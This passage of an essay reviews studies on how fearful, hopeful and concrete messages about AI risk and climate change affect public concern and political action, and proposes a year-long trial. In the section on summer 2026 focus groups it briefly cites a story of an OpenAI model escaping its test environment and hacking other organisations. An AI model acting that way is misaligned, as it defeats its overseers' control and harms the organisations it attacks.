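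| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | The fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly |

In the control group, 2% gave the risk the highest possible score, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article.

The hopeful article led to about as much support for regulation as the fearful one, even though more fearful readers were more likely to support it. This was at least partly because readers of the hopeful article rated regulation as more effective and found the article more credible. Support for a pause, however, was lower among readers who felt more hopeful. Someone who has just read about promising safety work may reasonably see less need for a pause.

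Johanna advises caution about the results because this was a hurried first study that tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter on the post added that some other difference between the articles could explain the results, since there was only one article for each tone. The role of perceived effectiveness is also uncertain, because Johanna randomised the articles, not people's beliefs about regulation, and people who already favour regulation may rate it as more effective for that reason. The study measured opinions and intentions but not actions.

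*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the themes of messages about AI rather than their tones. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans read short messages about AI's effects on jobs, children, inequality and mental health, and about weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs were the most compelling, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, so catastrophic misuse may be easier to campaign on than extinction.

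Participants only compared messages, though Trippenbach and colleagues present the results as evidence of what drives people to act. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all six would move people to write letters. The researchers included no group that saw no message, and they did not ask participants whether anyone could reduce the dangers. They also have an interest in the subject, since they work for organisations such as the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State and aim to mobilise the public on AI. The results support their recommended strategy of starting with everyday harms and building towards rules that also cover catastrophes.

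Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that strategy. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to retrain instead of taking political action. Granulo and colleagues' experiments suggest it might even put people off politics.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

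The average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers changed most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

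The study had no control group and no later follow-up, and the speaker was one of its authors. It also didn't measure perceived control. The survey asked people only how confident they were in their own estimates. It told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a high estimate of the danger doesn't necessarily mean they thought nothing could reduce it.

Making the threat seem closer may not help much either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support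 for retraining, a basic income and other policies hardly changed.

People who doubt that any policy would work have little reason to demand one sooner just because the danger is nearer. The experiment could not test that explanation, because the outcomes UC Merced lists include worry, policy support and people's confidence in their own predictions, but not whether they thought governments could manage the change.

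Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that real events can persuade people when forecasts don't. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July, warnings from AI executives didn't convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched.

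Participants supported specific rules, such as a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe, but some doubted that the rules would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly, and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did. A frightening incident does not resolve either doubt and may strengthen both. The groups were small and there was no control group, so the findings can suggest which doubts to study but not how common they are.

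### Bright futures and dark ones

Climate researchers have tested more directly whether a hopeful message makes people feel able to help. Discover's *climate of fear* describes an experiment in which an article ending with possible solutions left undergraduates more confident that science could solve the problem than an article ending with disaster did. But this is confidence in scientists, which readers can have without planning to do anything themselves.

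How a message ends seems to have less effect on people's belief in their own influence. When researchers gave 1,115 Americans a climate message with an optimistic, pessimistic or fatalistic ending, all three groups were about equally likely to agree that their own actions influence climate change. A single message therefore seems unlikely to make people more or less fatalistic.

Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, had 382 Americans read a blog post about the year 2040. In one version humanity had come together to deal with climate change, in another it had failed, and a third described both futures. A control group read about handwashing. None of the posts clearly changed intentions to take part in climate action. Intentions were highest after the post about failure, at 4.20 out of 7 compared with 3.65 in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance.

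The bright version made readers more hopeful than the control post only if they already had above-average faith in collective action. People with less faith tended to argue with it in their heads. A hopeful picture of a world with safe AI might fail in the same way, pleasing people who already think governments can cooperate while Elena lists reasons why companies would cheat.

More vivid messages don't necessarily help. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from 2050, which some parents saw as coming from their own child. Every version described one future with strong climate policies and one without. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on real donations. In an exploratory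 analysis, the letters also made the good future seem less likely. The main results cover only the 1,654 parents who opened the descriptions of both futures, and more parents in the letter groups than in the report group failed to do so, which weakens the comparison.

### Nerves, fear and company

In Bandura's account, people judge their abilities partly from bodily signals. A resident waiting to speak about AI at a council meeting may take their shaking hands as a sign that they will do badly. A practice run or a friend who explains that most speakers shake might help.

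The AI experiments measured fear of AI, not this kind of nervousness. A person can be terrified of AI but calm about writing a letter. Fear of AI may still affect action in other ways. In Johanna's study, fear and hope were both associated with stronger intentions to read and talk about the risk, so an article that stirs no emotion may be the least useful.

In the 63-country trial, a message designed to arouse negative emotions made people 12.1 percentage points more willing to share climate information on social media, but it was also one of the four messages that seemed to reduce tree planting. *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by some of the researchers, suggests that the enormous stakes may have made individual effort seem futile.

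That is possible, but the trial supports it only weakly. The other three messages that seemed to reduce tree planting were not all gloomy. One invited people to work together, and another had them write a letter to someone in a future generation. All four messages took a long time, which explains the pattern at least as well as despair does.

Pleasant feelings may matter more for keeping people involved. In the trial by Goldwert and colleagues, the promise of happiness and friendship made the success stories more effective, and students on the Dutch course said support from their classmates helped them act. An AI campaign could apply both findings by having people write their letters together over dinner. This would give them a reason to come back next month, even though the dinner itself wouldn't change the odds of the law passing.

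### How much confidence is honest?

Exaggerating how much control people have is the quickest way to raise their sense of control, but it would be dishonest and might make them do less. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people who read an optimistic message about carbon emissions were less motivated to help cut them than people who read a pessimistic one. Those who read the optimistic message also saw less risk to themselves and felt less distress. Troy and colleagues cite this work when they warn that hopeful messages can create a false sense of security.

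Whether a hopeful message makes people complacent probably depends on whose success it describes. A citizen who believes that "developers are making good progress on safety" can conclude that the problem is in capable hands and go back to other things. "Inspectors found this fault because the law let them in" gives the citizen a reason to support inspections. Both messages could be true, but voters can help bring about only the second kind of success.

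Exaggeration can also disappoint people later. Suppose an appeal that promises quick results recruits 100 letter-writers, while one that gives realistic odds recruits 70. If a fifth of the first group and two-fifths of the second are still writing a year later, the exaggerated appeal has 20 letter-writers left and the realistic one has 28. These figures are invented, but Rothman's theory about satisfaction predicts a difference of this kind. Even a true success story can become outdated. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the law that Goldwert and colleagues' participants had read about as a victory.

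Campaigners still have encouraging facts to use. Quinnipiac's poll, for example, found that a large majority supports independent safety standards, and many of those people, as well as politicians, may not know how common this view is. Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that American officials underestimate their constituents' support for clean energy policies. If officials make the same mistake about AI, a letter from a constituent gives them information they lack, and a campaign can honestly say so.

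Campaigners can also tell readers that the law would let inspectors test the most powerful models before release, but that it may not pass and would not cover models built abroad. They can add that the legislator in the readers' district is undecided and votes next month. Some readers will come away less confident than before, but those who do write to the legislator will have fewer reasons to feel misled if the law fails.

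### A trial that lasts a year

Experiments on AI risk have so far mostly measured people's opinions on the day they read something. A better trial would test whether accurate evidence about how much control people have leads them to act, and whether they keep acting. Researchers could randomly assign American adults to four groups and tell every group about the same proposed law on inspecting AI models.

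| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Control | Articles on an unrelated subject |
| Threat | Articles on catastrophic AI risk, with background on how AI works |
| Threat and evidence | The same account of the risk, but instead of the background, true accounts of what laws and campaigns have and have not achieved |
| Threat, evidence and practice | The same articles as the evidence group, then a workshop where participants write to their legislator, and three months of meetings in a small group that picks a local goal |

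The articles should all take the same time to read, because of what happened with the trees. Several people should write versions of each one, so that the results don't depend on a single article, as they may have in Johanna's study.

Participants would answer the questions about each link before reading the articles, immediately afterwards, and again at six and twelve months. A week after reading the articles, and at both follow-ups, they would get a web link for sending a real letter for or against the law. The researchers would count supporting and opposing letters separately. The main outcome would be whether a person sends a letter supporting the law at twelve months, nine months after the last meeting.

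If 3% of the threat group send a letter, the trial needs about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% in another group. The link records each letter, so people who ignore the follow-up survey count as not having written unless it recorded one. Missing replies are a bigger problem for the survey answers. If only a quarter reply, as in the climate trial, each group will have about 375 people, enough to detect a difference in beliefs of about 0.2 standard deviations. But those who reply will probably be the most interested, so the researchers should budget for decent payments and telephone reminders.

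Comparing the threat group with the evidence group is the most informative test of control beliefs, because the two groups differ only in what they read about whether action works. If the evidence strengthens belief in the later links and leads to more letters a year later, control beliefs probably help to sustain action. If it changes the beliefs but not the number of letters, campaigners should put their effort elsewhere. The workshop group may write more letters for other reasons, such as practice or friendship, so its results would show whether the whole package works but not which part is responsible.

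After the six-month survey, the researchers could send a random half of every group a truthful update on the law, including any defeats. This would show whether people's confidence needs renewing and whether bad news makes them stop writing letters. The researchers should also identify people who began overconfident, compared with estimates from legislators' staff, regulators and safety researchers. Honest evidence ought to make these people less confident, and the trial would show whether they then write fewer letters.
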